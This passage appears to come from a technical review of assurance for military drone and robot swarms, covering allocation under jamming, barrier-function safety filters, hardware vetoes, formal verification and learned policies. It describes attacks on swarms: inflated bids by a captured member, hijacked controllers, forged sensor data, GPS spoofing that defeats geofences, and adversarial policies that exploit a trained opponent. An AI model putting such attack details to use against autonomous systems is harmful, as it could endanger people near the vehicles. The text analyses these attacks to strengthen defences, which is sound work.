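When messages are lost, two drones can do the same task. Suppose A wins a search area but its bid never reaches B, so B searches the area too. A task can also be left undone. Suppose B outbids A for an area, and A drops it. Then B loses an earlier task in its bundle and has to drop the area as well, but jamming blocks the message that would tell A. A's list still shows B as the winner, so neither drone goes. A could reclaim the area after a period of silence, but then both drones might go.

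*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compared several allocation methods in simulation. In one test, four stationary robots exchanged messages to divide up ten points before setting off. A plan counted as stable if it gave each point to exactly one robot and then stayed the same for a set number of rounds. The table also gives the median computing time for 50 points when no messages were lost.

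| Method | How robots coordinate | Stable plans out of 100, no messages lost | Stable plans out of 100, half of messages lost | Computing time, 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACBBA | Bundle auction adapted to irregular message timing | 98 | 9 | 310 seconds |
| PI | Claims based on each point's effect on route length | 70 | 3 | 61 seconds |
| HIPC | Predicting teammates' plans, then checking their claims | 100 | 100 | 2.9 seconds |
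| DMCHBA | Each robot solves the same assignment problem | 100 | 100 | 0.15 seconds |
| DGA | Simulated evolution of plans for the whole team | 100 | 4 | 16 seconds |

DMCHBA's perfect result is less impressive than it looks because every robot started with the same correct list of points and positions. Each could therefore work out the whole plan without sending any allocation messages. Robots that had discovered different things during a mission would not have this advantage. HIPC's predictions also benefit from shared starting information, though its robots do exchange claims.

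The results were much better once the robots started moving, because they kept replanning until they had visited every point. With 40 per cent of messages lost, the best method's longest route grew only from 21.9 to 24.4 grid steps. When the aim was to minimise total travel, the methods averaged between 1.2 and 3.4 repeat visits per ten-point mission across all the degraded radio conditions. The simulation never dropped the messages that robots used to avoid collisions, so it tested how jamming affects task allocation more than how it affects the whole system.

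*Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes an event-triggered version of the bundle algorithm that cut communication by 52 per cent without making allocation worse. However, robots may still have to bid again when they make new discoveries. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) identifies tasks that appear or change mid-mission as a main difficulty for the algorithm.

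The guarantee of half also assumes that bids reflect real scores. A captured member could win areas with inflated bids and never search them, much as the invented teammates did in the Sybil attack.

### Tasks that need several machines

According to the survey *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the standard bundle algorithm assumes that team members are similar, but in real teams they often differ. This criticism seems too strong for tasks that one machine can do alone, since a slow drone can bid less than a fast one and a drone without the right sensor can make no bid. The serious problems start when a task needs several machines.

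Suppose surveying a flooded tunnel takes one robot with a sonar and another with a powerful lamp and camera. The survey is worth 100 if both go and nothing if only one does. Each robot can instead do a small job on its own, worth 1. Neither robot gains anything by joining the survey first, so a greedy auction gives each robot its small job. The total is 2 when it could have been 100, and the share would be even smaller if the survey were worth more. The auction therefore can't guarantee any fixed percentage of the best possible total, because the second robot to join the survey adds more value than the first, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

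The same problem can arise with only one machine. Suppose two shipwrecks lie close together, 30 kilometres from a drone. Mapping each wreck earns 40 points, minus one point per kilometre flown. The first is worth 10 points, but once the drone is there, the second may be worth 39. The auction's guarantees no longer apply, because a bid can rise after the drone takes another task. Designers can cap later bids so that the auction still settles, but those bids then understate the task's worth, so the guarantee of half is lost.

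Martin, Butler and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to tasks that need teams in *Collaborative Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Through Iterative Clustering*. Their algorithm repeatedly sorts robots and tasks into small clusters and finds the best assignment within each. It keeps every robot in the same cluster as its current task, so it can always retain the old assignment, and the total score never falls.

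But the algorithm can get stuck on a plan that isn't the best. If the sonar robot and the camera robot are in a cluster with the tunnel survey, the algorithm will find the assignment worth 100. If a survey needs three robots and each cluster holds only two, it may never find the assignment that completes the survey. Larger clusters make this less likely but take longer to solve. The algorithm guarantees that the plan won't get worse, which is useful when a swarm already has a decent plan, but it doesn't show how close that plan is to the best.

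Extra machines may not help either. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts* (2026) points out that a larger fleet can still fail if it lacks robots suited to the bottleneck tasks. For instance, adding twenty camera drones won't speed up the tunnel surveys if they all depend on the team's only sonar.

### Results with larger teams

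*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest field result, from Northrop Grumman's work for DARPA's OFFSET programme. In a November 2021 experiment, one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. This is good evidence that a mixed group of that size can receive and carry out high-level orders. It doesn't establish how close the division of work came to the best possible. That would require comparing it with the best plan, or at least with an upper limit on the best plan's score.

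Simulations allow better comparisons between methods, but usually with smaller teams. Lott and Honary tested up to 24 robots. On their largest grid, which had ten points to visit, increasing the team from 14 robots to 24 shortened the longest route by only 1.5 per cent, which is unsurprising because there were already more robots than points.

Adding robots can make a team slower, for example when they get in one another's way. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025) gives a method for finding the best division of robots among tasks in such cases. The method assumes identical robots, independent tasks, a central computer and advance knowledge of how each task's performance changes with the number of robots. A mixed swarm under jamming would probably violate several of these assumptions.

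### A share of a designer's score

These guarantees apply to a score that a designer has written, and a plan with half the best score can be much less than half as useful. Suppose each of ten search areas earns 100 points, minus one point for every minute before a drone reaches it. If the best plan reaches an area in five minutes on average, it scores 950. A plan that takes 52.5 minutes on average scores 475, exactly half, but might be useless to someone in the water.

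The choice of score also changes which machine does what. In Lott and Honary's test with no lost messages, DMCHBA's longest route was typically 22.5 steps and its total travel 70. HIPC's longest route was 40 steps, but its total was 51.5. DMCHBA's plan is better if the search has to finish quickly, and HIPC's is better if fuel is scarce. A guarantee for one aim doesn't carry over to the other. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* similarly warns that the usual bundle-algorithm scores don't inherently reward short total travel.

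A score can also leave out something that matters legally or morally. Suppose drones searching a flooded town are scored only on the number of houses they search, at one point each. One plan searches 100 houses but repeatedly crosses the path of rescue helicopters, while another searches 90 and stays clear. The algorithm should prefer the first plan, and every theorem about the algorithm still holds. Deducting five points from the first plan for crossing the path wouldn't change the choice, because it would still score 95 to the other's 90. The designer could instead forbid any assignment that crosses the path, but would have to think of the danger before launch, and the drones would need to know where the path was.

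The same limitation applies to the law of war. If the score omits civilian harm, a guarantee of reaching some share of the best possible score can't replace the judgement that proportionality requires, because the swarm could achieve even the best score while causing any amount of civilian harm.

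## Can collisions and forbidden areas be ruled out for hundreds of vehicles?

Collisions can be ruled out mathematically for a swarm of any size if every vehicle always has a safe command available, its measurements are accurate to within a known margin, and its neighbours follow the same rules. Those conditions are hard to meet with hundreds of vehicles, and in one set of simulations with about 1,000 vehicles, up to a fifth collided with something. Keeping vehicles out of forbidden areas is easier because each one can avoid them without the others' help, but it has to know where it is.

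### How a barrier function works

A *barrier function* $h$ assigns each state $x$ of the robots a number that is non-negative when they are safe. The states with $h(x) \ge 0$ form the *safe set*. For a drone that must stay out of a restricted area, $h$ could be its distance in metres from the area's edge.

The method limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under command $u$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function that equals zero at zero. If $\alpha(h) = h/2$, the drone may approach the edge at up to 20 metres per second from 40 metres away, at up to 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, and not at all once it reaches the edge. A drone that always approaches at the maximum allowed speed halves its distance to the edge every 1.4 seconds and never crosses it.

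*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the main theorem. A vehicle that starts in the safe set stays there if its commands always meet the condition and don't jump as the state changes, and if $h$ has a non-zero slope at the edge of the set. If a gust pushes the vehicle out, $h$ becomes negative and the condition requires it to rise, which brings the vehicle back. Some earlier methods required that $h$ never fall, so a drone five kilometres from a forbidden area could not have moved any closer.

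A small optimisation then corrects unsafe commands:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

The filter finds the permitted command closest to the desired one, $u_{\text{des}}$. If a drone is 10 metres from the edge of a forbidden area and its planner commands 12 metres per second toward the area and 3 along the edge, the filter reduces the speed toward the area to 5 and leaves the speed along the edge unchanged. The proof doesn't depend on whether the desired command comes from an auction, a flocking rule or a neural network, so designers can add a filter to software that nobody has proved safe.

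### Room to brake

The example assumes that the drone can change speed instantly. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) gives the simplest function for a pair of robots, which is their squared distance minus the square of a safety margin. This is not enough for real vehicles, which cannot change speed instantly. For two drones 8 metres apart with a 2-metre margin, the function equals 60, well above the safety limit of zero, but they will probably crash if they are closing at 20 metres per second.

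Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, therefore include braking:

$$h_{ij} = \sqrt{2(a_i + a_j)(d_{ij} - D)} - v_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the two vehicles' maximum decelerations, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, $D$ is the separation they must keep and $v_{ij}$ is their closing speed. The square root is the highest closing speed from which they can still stop before coming closer than $D$.

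Suppose two drones fly straight at each other at 10 metres per second, and each can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Each needs $10^2/(2 \times 5) = 10$ metres to stop, so they must start braking when they are 20 metres plus the required separation $D$ apart. If 0.2 seconds pass between measuring the distance and starting to brake, the gap closes by another 4 metres, so they have to react at 24 metres plus $D$. At twice the speed, this rises to 88 metres plus $D$, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. *Collision-Aware Density-Driven Control of Multi-Agent Systems via Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses the same idea for obstacles, with a second barrier that lowers the permitted approach speed as the vehicle gets closer.

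In a mixed swarm, vehicles can share the braking unequally. If an agile drone can brake at 8 and a heavy one at 2, their combined braking is still 10, and Wang and colleagues give the agile drone four-fifths of the responsibility for avoiding a collision. A robot that doesn't know how hard its neighbour can brake estimates this from local measurements. Wang and colleagues tested the method on four real ground robots.

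### From two vehicles to hundreds

A swarm of 100 vehicles has 4,950 pairs that could collide, and a swarm of 500 has 124,750. A central computer could correct all the commands together, but it would need every vehicle's position and velocity many times a second.

Decentralised versions split the condition for each pair of vehicles into two parts, one for each vehicle. If both vehicles satisfy their parts, the whole condition holds, so neither has to know what the other is about to do. Vehicles also ignore anything too far away to hit them soon. In the example, a range of 50 metres is ample if the sensors detect everything within it. Because vehicles keep a minimum separation, only a limited number fit inside that range, which limits the work each vehicle must do however large the swarm becomes.

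Central control may not even be better. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) compared filters for simulated automated cars. The central filter was as safe as the decentralised one and let as much traffic through, but it triggered emergency manoeuvres more than twice as often (7.4 per 1,000 vehicle steps, against 3.3) because it made both cars in a conflict perform one. The decentralised filter needed 12.6 milliseconds per step, well within the 100 available. However, a variant that differed only in how it divided each condition left the set of states covered by the guarantee in 4 of 60 runs, though no collision followed.

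Forbidden areas are simpler to handle than collisions because each vehicle can be checked separately. With three forbidden areas, each vehicle has three extra conditions to meet, whether the swarm has ten vehicles or a thousand, and it can meet them without exchanging messages. An aircraft that can't hover needs room to turn. At 25 metres per second and a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, its turning radius is 125 metres, so it must begin turning at least that far from a straight boundary it is approaching head-on.

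### When no safe command exists

A filter can only choose commands that the vehicles can carry out. A drone with a top speed of 15 metres per second can't hold its position in a wind of 20 metres per second, so no filter will keep it out of an area downwind. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a barrier function that includes limits on the size of a command and on how quickly it can change.

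Conditions can also conflict. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, give an exact test for whether a group has any safe command. In simplified notation, they calculate

$$M(x) = \min_{\lambda} \Big[ \sum_k \lambda_k b_k(x) + \sum_i s_i(x,\lambda) \Big]$$

$b_k$ is the margin by which condition $k$ would hold with all controls at zero, and it is negative if the vehicles have to act. The weights $\lambda_k$ are non-negative and add up to one. The term $s_i$ is the most that vehicle $i$ can contribute toward the weighted conditions. A safe command exists if and only if $M$ is at least zero. If two drones need a combined deceleration of 12 and can manage only 10, $M$ is −2.

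The weights reveal conflicts that checking each condition alone would miss. Suppose two vehicles that won't give way approach a drone from opposite sides, and each condition requires it to accelerate away at 3 metres per second squared. The drone could easily satisfy either condition alone, but with equal weights its contributions cancel and $M$ is −3. Sah and Keshavan prove that when contributions cancel like this and the remaining demand is unmet, no increase in actuator power produces a safe command. Retuning $\alpha$ can reduce the demand but can't increase what the vehicles can supply.

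They also use the test to divide responsibility among the vehicles, giving as much slack as possible to whichever has the least. In simulation, this reduced the share of control steps with no safe command from about 50 per cent to 6.2 per cent, and the number of runs with a safety violation from 118 of 160 to 24 (15 per cent). The test covers only the present instant, so a group that passes it now may have no safe command a second later.

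### Errors and uncooperative vehicles

Drones must react farther apart when their measurements may be wrong. If each drone's position may be off by 3 metres, the measured gap may be off by 6, so the two drones in the example must react at 30 metres instead of 24. If they are closing at 22 metres per second rather than the estimated 20, they need about 29 metres even with perfect positions. Disturbances such as wind have a similar effect. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that vehicles subject to such disturbances stay within a relaxed version of the safe set but may leave the original, so designers should leave a margin when they set its boundaries.

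All this requires a firm limit on the error. If large errors are rare but possible, the guarantee becomes probabilistic, and the risk of a collision somewhere grows with the size of the swarm. A swarm of 100 vehicles with six close neighbours each has 300 neighbouring pairs. If each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of colliding in any second, the swarm will average about one collision an hour.

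The 20-metre figure also depends on both drones braking. If one carries on at 10 metres per second, the other has to stop and then back away at the same speed, which requires a 40-metre gap. A drone can't indefinitely avoid a faster one that deliberately chases it. Treating an uncooperative vehicle as cooperative risks a crash, but if designers treat every neighbour as uncooperative, the whole swarm has to spread out or slow down.

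### Safe but stuck

Suppose two drones meet head-on, each with its goal directly behind the other. Both planners command straight-ahead flight. The smallest correction that prevents a collision is to slow down, so the filters stop both drones, and neither moves aside. This is a *deadlock*, in which the drones are safe but make no progress. Hovering drains their batteries, so they can't stay safe this way forever.

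Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, showed that in a deadlock the pull toward each robot's goal exactly balances the push from the safety conditions. Deadlock happens at the edge of the safe set, when the robots are as close together as those conditions allow. They devised a decentralised procedure that provably gets robots out of deadlock and to their goals. But the complexity of their analysis grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots, which is discouraging for a swarm of hundreds. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) identifies starting positions, goals and controller settings that always lead to deadlock, so planners could avoid some of them.

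Doorways and intersections are especially difficult to navigate. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) described it as an open problem to prevent deadlock optimally, with minimal interference and no central control. Its method makes robots adjust their motion before they get stuck. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) changes a robot's motion only when an indicator shows that the robot needs help.

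### Learned barrier functions

Barrier functions are difficult to write by hand for vehicles with complicated dynamics and limited actuators. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) trained one neural network to produce a barrier function and another to choose the commands. They let simulated robots move under the current controller and labelled a state safe if no collision followed within a set number of steps, usually 32. They then adjusted both networks to make $h$ positive in safe states and negative in collisions, and to satisfy the barrier condition in the sampled states.

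They also proved that a single function of this kind can certify a swarm of any size, because the function depends only on a robot's neighbourhood. However, the theorem requires the condition to hold in every state, and training checks only a sample of states. The GCBF+ paper describes formal verification of the trained networks as "difficult, if not impossible", and nobody has shown that the theorem applies to them.

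In simulations with up to 1,024 robots, more than 80 per cent avoided every collision using a method trained with 8. Up to about 200 robots did collide, and they kept moving afterwards, which real drones wouldn't. In some tests with 1,024 robots, 128 obstacles and simpler dynamics, over 98 per cent reached their goals without a collision.

With a cautious setting, hand-written filters were about as safe as GCBF+, but far fewer robots reached their goals. With a bolder setting, they required more than the actuators could deliver and were less safe. The centralized version became too slow to test beyond 32 robots. As crowding increased, fewer robots reached their goals with GCBF+, probably because of deadlocks.

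The real flights used at most eight small drones, and a laptop calculated their commands. No collisions occurred in 32 trials with six drones, which is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent per trial.

### A simple controller that can take over

*Run-time assurance* is a way to keep a vehicle safe when its main controller may be too complicated to verify. A monitor checks each command before the vehicle carries it out. The monitor allows the command if a simple, trusted controller could still bring the vehicle to safety afterward. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over, for instance by braking to a hover. Engineers then need to prove only that the monitor and the simple controller work. The best-known version is Simplex, and ASTM F3269, a standard for uncrewed aircraft, follows a similar approach.

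Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* that these monitors are software, so an attacker who takes over the vehicle's computer may be able to disable the monitor too.

*Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes putting the last check in hardware. The coordination software, TB-CSPN, represents a mission as a network of steps, each of which can happen only when the required items are present. For example, a mission needs both a confirmed threat and a person's authorisation. Below the software, an analogue circuit between each vehicle's controller and its motors limits thrust, tilt, temperature and closeness to obstacles. The circuit also has an emergency stop and reacts if a radio guard tone disappears. Any one of these limits can block a command.

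That paper explicitly presents its contribution as a design, without benchmarks or large-scale hardware tests. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* tested parts of the design in simulation, with two drones and one ground vehicle.

| Attack | Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged order sends a drone toward a building | Veto applied by the honest controller or by a separate gate | No collisions in 20 runs |
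| Hijacked controller flies a drone at a building | Veto left to the hijacked controller | 10 collisions in 10 runs |
| Hijacked controller flies a drone at a building | Veto applied by a separate gate | No collisions in 10 runs |
| Forged sensor data show an intruder that doesn't exist | Supervisor authorises a response | Mission launched in all 10 runs |
| Forged sensor data show an intruder that doesn't exist | Supervisor refuses | No mission in 10 runs |
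| Safety board's clock held at zero | Healthy vehicle | Vehicle grounded in all 10 runs |
| Clock frozen at a plausible time, then sensors stop | Board tested alone | Out-of-date readings never noticed in 10 runs |

The hijacking result is the clearest because the two arrangements differed only in where the veto took effect. But ten runs without a collision are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28 per cent, as Borghoff and colleagues acknowledge. The simulation also supported the coordination logic, since no mission formed in 60 runs where evidence conflicted, arrived too late or lacked authorisation.

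The most instructive failure was a collision between two drones. In an early version, the software kept reassigning a target to whichever drone was nearest, so both drones ended up flying toward the same point. Each had a single proximity beam pointing forward, and they approached each other from above and below, outside the beams. The tilt limit triggered only after the impact, too late to help. Assigning each target only once fixed the software, but the sensors still had blind spots.

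Only a design argument supports the central claim that the hardware would protect a vehicle even if an attacker controlled all its software. The simulated safety board ran on the same computer as the software it guarded. Nobody tested the analogue circuit's reaction time, its ability to cut the motors, the thrust limits or the emergency stop. Results from three vehicles also can't establish how the design would work with hundreds.

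### Where the method stops

The original design has no hardware limit based on a map boundary. An analogue circuit can measure tilt or the distance to a wall directly, but a line around a hospital exists only in coordinates, so enforcing it requires an estimate of position. Suppose false satellite signals shift a drone's estimated position 500 metres to the west. The drone could be 300 metres inside a forbidden area while its computer calculates that it is 200 metres outside. The barrier function would then be well above zero, and the filter would let the drone continue. Jamming is less deceptive, since a drone that detects the loss of its position can widen its margins or turn back. Collision avoidance may still work under either false signals or jamming if the drones measure the distances between them directly.

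Civilian status is harder still, because it is a legal judgement that depends on who the person is and what they are doing, and sensors don't measure it. A designer could train a classifier to estimate the probability that someone is a combatant, define $h$ as that probability minus 0.95, and have the filter block any attack for which $h$ is negative. But even if the filter worked perfectly, it would guarantee only that the classifier's estimate was at least 0.95. If the classifier gave a farmer carrying a shovel a score of 0.97, the filter would not block the attack. In the TB-CSPN simulation, the experimenters forced one module to label a contact as likely civilian traffic, and no mission followed. This supports the claim that the software acts on the label, but it doesn't show whether such labels would be correct.

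Status can also change suddenly, with no gradual approach for the barrier condition to slow. A drone nears a boundary gradually, so it has time to brake, but a soldier who surrenders becomes protected at once, perhaps when a weapon is already on its way.

People can define some judgements as forbidden areas before launch, for example by marking off a hospital and its grounds. A filter can then keep the swarm out of those areas, but it won't protect patients who have since moved to a school across the road.

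## Can a swarm's behaviour be proved or tested before launch?

Before launch, engineers can prove that a simplified model of a swarm never does certain things, and they can estimate how often the real swarm fails in the conditions they test. These methods fall well short of full assurance for a large mixed swarm that has learned its behaviour and faces an enemy. The proofs leave out much of the physical world, and an enemy can create conditions that nobody tested.

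### Checking every state

*Model checking* is an automatic way to prove that a design never does something forbidden. A program starts from the design's initial state and works out every state that could come next, then every state that could follow those, until it finds no new ones. If it reaches a forbidden state, it prints the steps that led there, so engineers can see what to fix. If it never reaches one, it has proved that the design can't do what is forbidden. Field tests and simulations, by contrast, cover only particular instances of a swarm's behaviour, as the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) points out.

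A swarm has far too many states to check one by one. If each member can be in any of ten states, such as launching, searching, relaying or returning, two members have 100 joint states and 100 members have $10^{100}$. A computer that checked a billion of these every second would need about $10^{91}$ seconds, and the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. These ten states also leave out where each member is. Including its position on a map of 10,000 squares would give each member 100,000 states and the swarm $10^{500}$.

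The problem shrinks a great deal if all members are identical, because the program only has to record how many members are in each state, not which ones. For 100 members with ten states, that leaves about 4.3 trillion combinations, which is large but no longer hopeless. According to *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020), this kind of counting makes many verification problems solvable. Counting helps much less with a heterogeneous swarm. With four types of 25 members each, there are about $7.6 \times 10^{30}$ combinations. The counts also don't record who can hear whom, so the method suits swarms in which any member can interact with any other.

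*Probabilistic model checking* adds a probability to each step, so the program can calculate how likely an event is. The best-known tool, PRISM, can return the probability that a property holds rather than a plain yes or no, as *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) explains. Engineers can also use PRISM to generate the robots' strategies, an approach that *Synthesising Robust Controllers for Robot Collectives with Recurrent Tasks* (2024) develops.

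*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) applies PRISM to a swarm whose robots might stray into the zone around a fire exit. With data from a low-fidelity simulator, 14 of the model's states, or 7 per cent, had a robot in the red zone at the exit. With data from a high-fidelity simulator, the figure was 46 states, or 23 per cent. These percentages count states and don't measure the chance of an incident, because a swarm may visit some states much more often than others. The threefold difference comes entirely from the data that went into the model, and PRISM cannot show which simulator is closer to the real robots.

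### Proofs for any number of members

A commander may launch 40 drones one day and 70 the next, so a proof that covers every swarm size would be useful. In *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, Apt and Kozen (1986) proved that checking a property for every size is *undecidable*, meaning that no program can give the correct answer in every case, however long it runs. This is true even when each member has only finitely many states.

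Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, describe how such proofs usually work. One member acts as the controller of a simple computer and $n$ others store its numbers, so the group can imitate the computer for $n$ steps. A large enough group will reach the state that represents stopping if the computer eventually stops, but no group will if it runs forever. A program that could check groups of every size could therefore determine whether any given computer program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

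People can still prove things about particular local rules. For example, the theorem of Jadbabaie and colleagues on aligning headings holds for any number of members. But proofs by hand take skill and can be wrong. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (2017), Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues note that handmade proofs for swarms of simple robots have turned out to be error-prone, so they looked for automatic ones.

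Automatic proofs are possible for some restricted kinds of swarm. The most convenient kinds have a *cutoff*, a size beyond which adding members can't change whether a property holds, so checking swarms up to that size also covers all larger ones. The table lists results that Bloem and colleagues survey, followed by two from Sangnier and colleagues.

| How members interact | Can a program check all sizes? |
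|---|---|
| They pass a single token, carrying no data, around a ring | Yes, by checking rings of 2 to 5 members, depending on the property |
| They pass a token that carries data around a ring | Not in general |
| A member may act if at least one other is in a given state | Yes, with a cutoff of the number of states per member plus two |
| They use reliable short-range radio, in chains of any length | Not in general, even for whether a member can ever reach a given state |
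| They use short-range radio that may lose any message | Yes, for whether a member can reach a given state |
| They move around a ring of locations, all in step | Yes, for safety |
| They move around a ring of locations, each in its own time | Not in general, though one class of algorithms is an exception |

If members have ten states and act only when at least one other member is in a given state, the cutoff is 12. A swarm of 12 has 293,930 combinations if the program counts how many members are in each state instead of tracking each one, so an ordinary laptop could settle the question for a swarm of any size.

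The radio results show that, surprisingly, unreliable links make verification easier. Lost messages stop the swarm from imitating a computer, so the argument for undecidability no longer works. Bloem and colleagues add that losing messages at random points is equivalent to a network that changes as members move, which is close to a real swarm's situation. The model also includes runs in which no message is lost, so a swarm that passes a safety check with lossy links is safe with perfect ones too. However, the check may raise false alarms by finding failures that need a very unlikely series of losses.

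All these results assume that members have a limited number of states and exchange messages instantly. Real drones have continuously varying positions, speeds and battery levels, and their messages take time. A cutoff also may not exist, as *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) acknowledges about its own method. Automatic proofs for all sizes are therefore much more useful for the coordination logic, such as the rules for choosing a new leader, than for flight.

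The same family of methods can estimate how many faults a swarm can tolerate. The 2018 survey describes a swarm that stayed together using a local rule called the alpha algorithm. One robot's wheels didn't turn, but everything else on it worked, and it held the whole swarm in place because the others stayed close to it. No test of a single robot would have found this problem, because it came from how the working robots responded. Kouvaros and Lomuscio later added faults to a model of this algorithm and calculated the ratio of faulty to working robots at which the algorithm fails.

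### Describing the swarm as a density

For very large swarms, mathematicians can give up tracking members and describe only what fraction is in each state. Let $\rho_s$ be the fraction in state $s$, and let $q_{rs}$ be the rate at which a member in state $r$ switches to state $s$, which may depend on what the rest of the swarm is doing. Then

$$\frac{d\rho_s}{dt} = \sum_{r \neq s} \rho_r\, q_{rs}(\rho) - \rho_s \sum_{r \neq s} q_{sr}(\rho)$$

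The first sum counts members entering the state and the second counts members leaving it. Each state has one equation, so the amount of computation is the same for a hundred members as for a million. Adding position turns the fractions into a density over the map, like the density of a gas.

If drones search for an average of an hour between recharges that take an average of 15 minutes, the equations predict that 20 per cent will be recharging at any time once the swarm has settled down. If the drones act independently, the actual share typically differs from this by about 7 percentage points in a swarm of 30, 4 points in a swarm of 100 and 0.4 points in a swarm of 10,000. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of drones, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many drones.

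The main theorem extends this to members that influence one another. Over any fixed period, the fractions in the real swarm approach the solution of the equations as $N$ grows, with a typical error of the same order. The theorem requires that the rates change smoothly with the fractions and that members of the same type be interchangeable. If the swarm is spread over a map, each patch of ground must also contain enough members for a density to make sense. The theorem doesn't cover unlimited time. A swarm that can settle into either of two arrangements may eventually jump between them by chance, though the equations predict it never will.

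These models provide little information about a single stray drone. In a swarm of 10,000, one drone over a hospital changes the density by 0.01 percentage points, a fortieth of the ordinary variation in the example. An engineer might reasonably round a prediction of 0.01 per cent of the swarm over the hospital to zero, although it means that one drone is there on average at every moment. The models are still useful for deciding how many drones to send or how many chargers to bring.

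Some models leave out location. The 2018 survey describes one that uses joining and leaving probabilities from a study of cockroaches to predict the chance that robots will gather into clusters, but not where. Verbruggen adds that models of the whole group often fail in real swarms because members act at different times, with deliberate randomness and without information about the whole group.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

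The methods described so far assume a rule that can be analysed. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a computer produces the rule by trial and error. Each simulated member has a neural network that turns what it senses and hears into an action. After each of a very large number of attempts, the training program scores the team and adjusts the networks to make actions that led to high scores more likely. During training, the program can often use information about the whole simulation to evaluate each action, but afterwards each member has only its own observations. The result is a *policy*, a large table of numbers that works in the training conditions for reasons that may be hard to find.

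Some learned rules do well with large groups. *Distributed Swarm Morphogenesis with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) used a learned local rule to form shapes such as a tree, a lizard and a pretzel with 250 simulated robots. Accuracy approached 1, the highest possible score, though shapes with narrow parts took longer. But if 99 per cent of the robots end up inside the shape, two or three of the 250 are in the wrong place, and that error would be more serious if the robots were armed vehicles.

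A policy's score can also give a misleading picture of how team size affects performance. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) tested a vision-only controller with two and then four simulated robots in a corridor with a narrow passage. The reward slightly more than doubled, from 2,977 points to 6,134, and so did the total distance travelled. But the number of sectors explored rose only from 18.2 to 22.5, or 24 per cent. The paper considers this encouraging, because halving the team doesn't halve the coverage. However, doubling the team might speed up a search much less than the increase in reward suggests.

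In principle, engineers can prove properties of a neural network directly. Many networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative ("off") and pass it on unchanged otherwise ("on"). Once we fix which units are on, the network becomes a linear formula that is easy to check. A network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ on-off patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so verification tools calculate limits on each unit's output and rule out most patterns without examining them. In a well-known early success, researchers proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units and five inputs each. Newer tools handle much larger networks, but usually for narrower questions, such as whether the output stays the same when one particular input changes slightly.

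Verifying a swarm is a much bigger problem than verifying one network. If 100 members each have a network of 300 units, the swarm has 30,000 units. To follow it for 50 steps, a verification tool has to account for 1.5 million units, linked by the motion of the vehicles and by whichever messages get through. GCBF+, for example, did well in simulations of 1,024 robots, but nobody has verified its networks.

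Unfamiliar conditions can also change what a policy does. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, give the example of a vision system trained on summer images that behaves differently once the leaves change colour. They argue that a network's own confidence can't serve as the safety check, because it may be high even when the network is wrong about conditions absent from its training. Their company sells a system with a separate rule-based check, so they have a stake in this conclusion, but the argument seems right. Unfamiliar teammates can cause the same problem, because a policy trained alongside copies of itself may rely on behaviour that another manufacturer's drones don't share.

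An adaptive opponent is worse than an unfamiliar one, because it looks for the policy's weaknesses. In the board game Go, researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which plays better than any human. The program won more than 90 per cent of its games against KataGo by steering it into unusual positions, although amateurs could easily beat the program. The same could happen to a learned swarm that wins 95 per cent of simulated battles against its training opponents. An enemy who captures one drone could copy its policy, test thousands of tactics against it in simulation and then use one that wins.

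### What a clean test record shows

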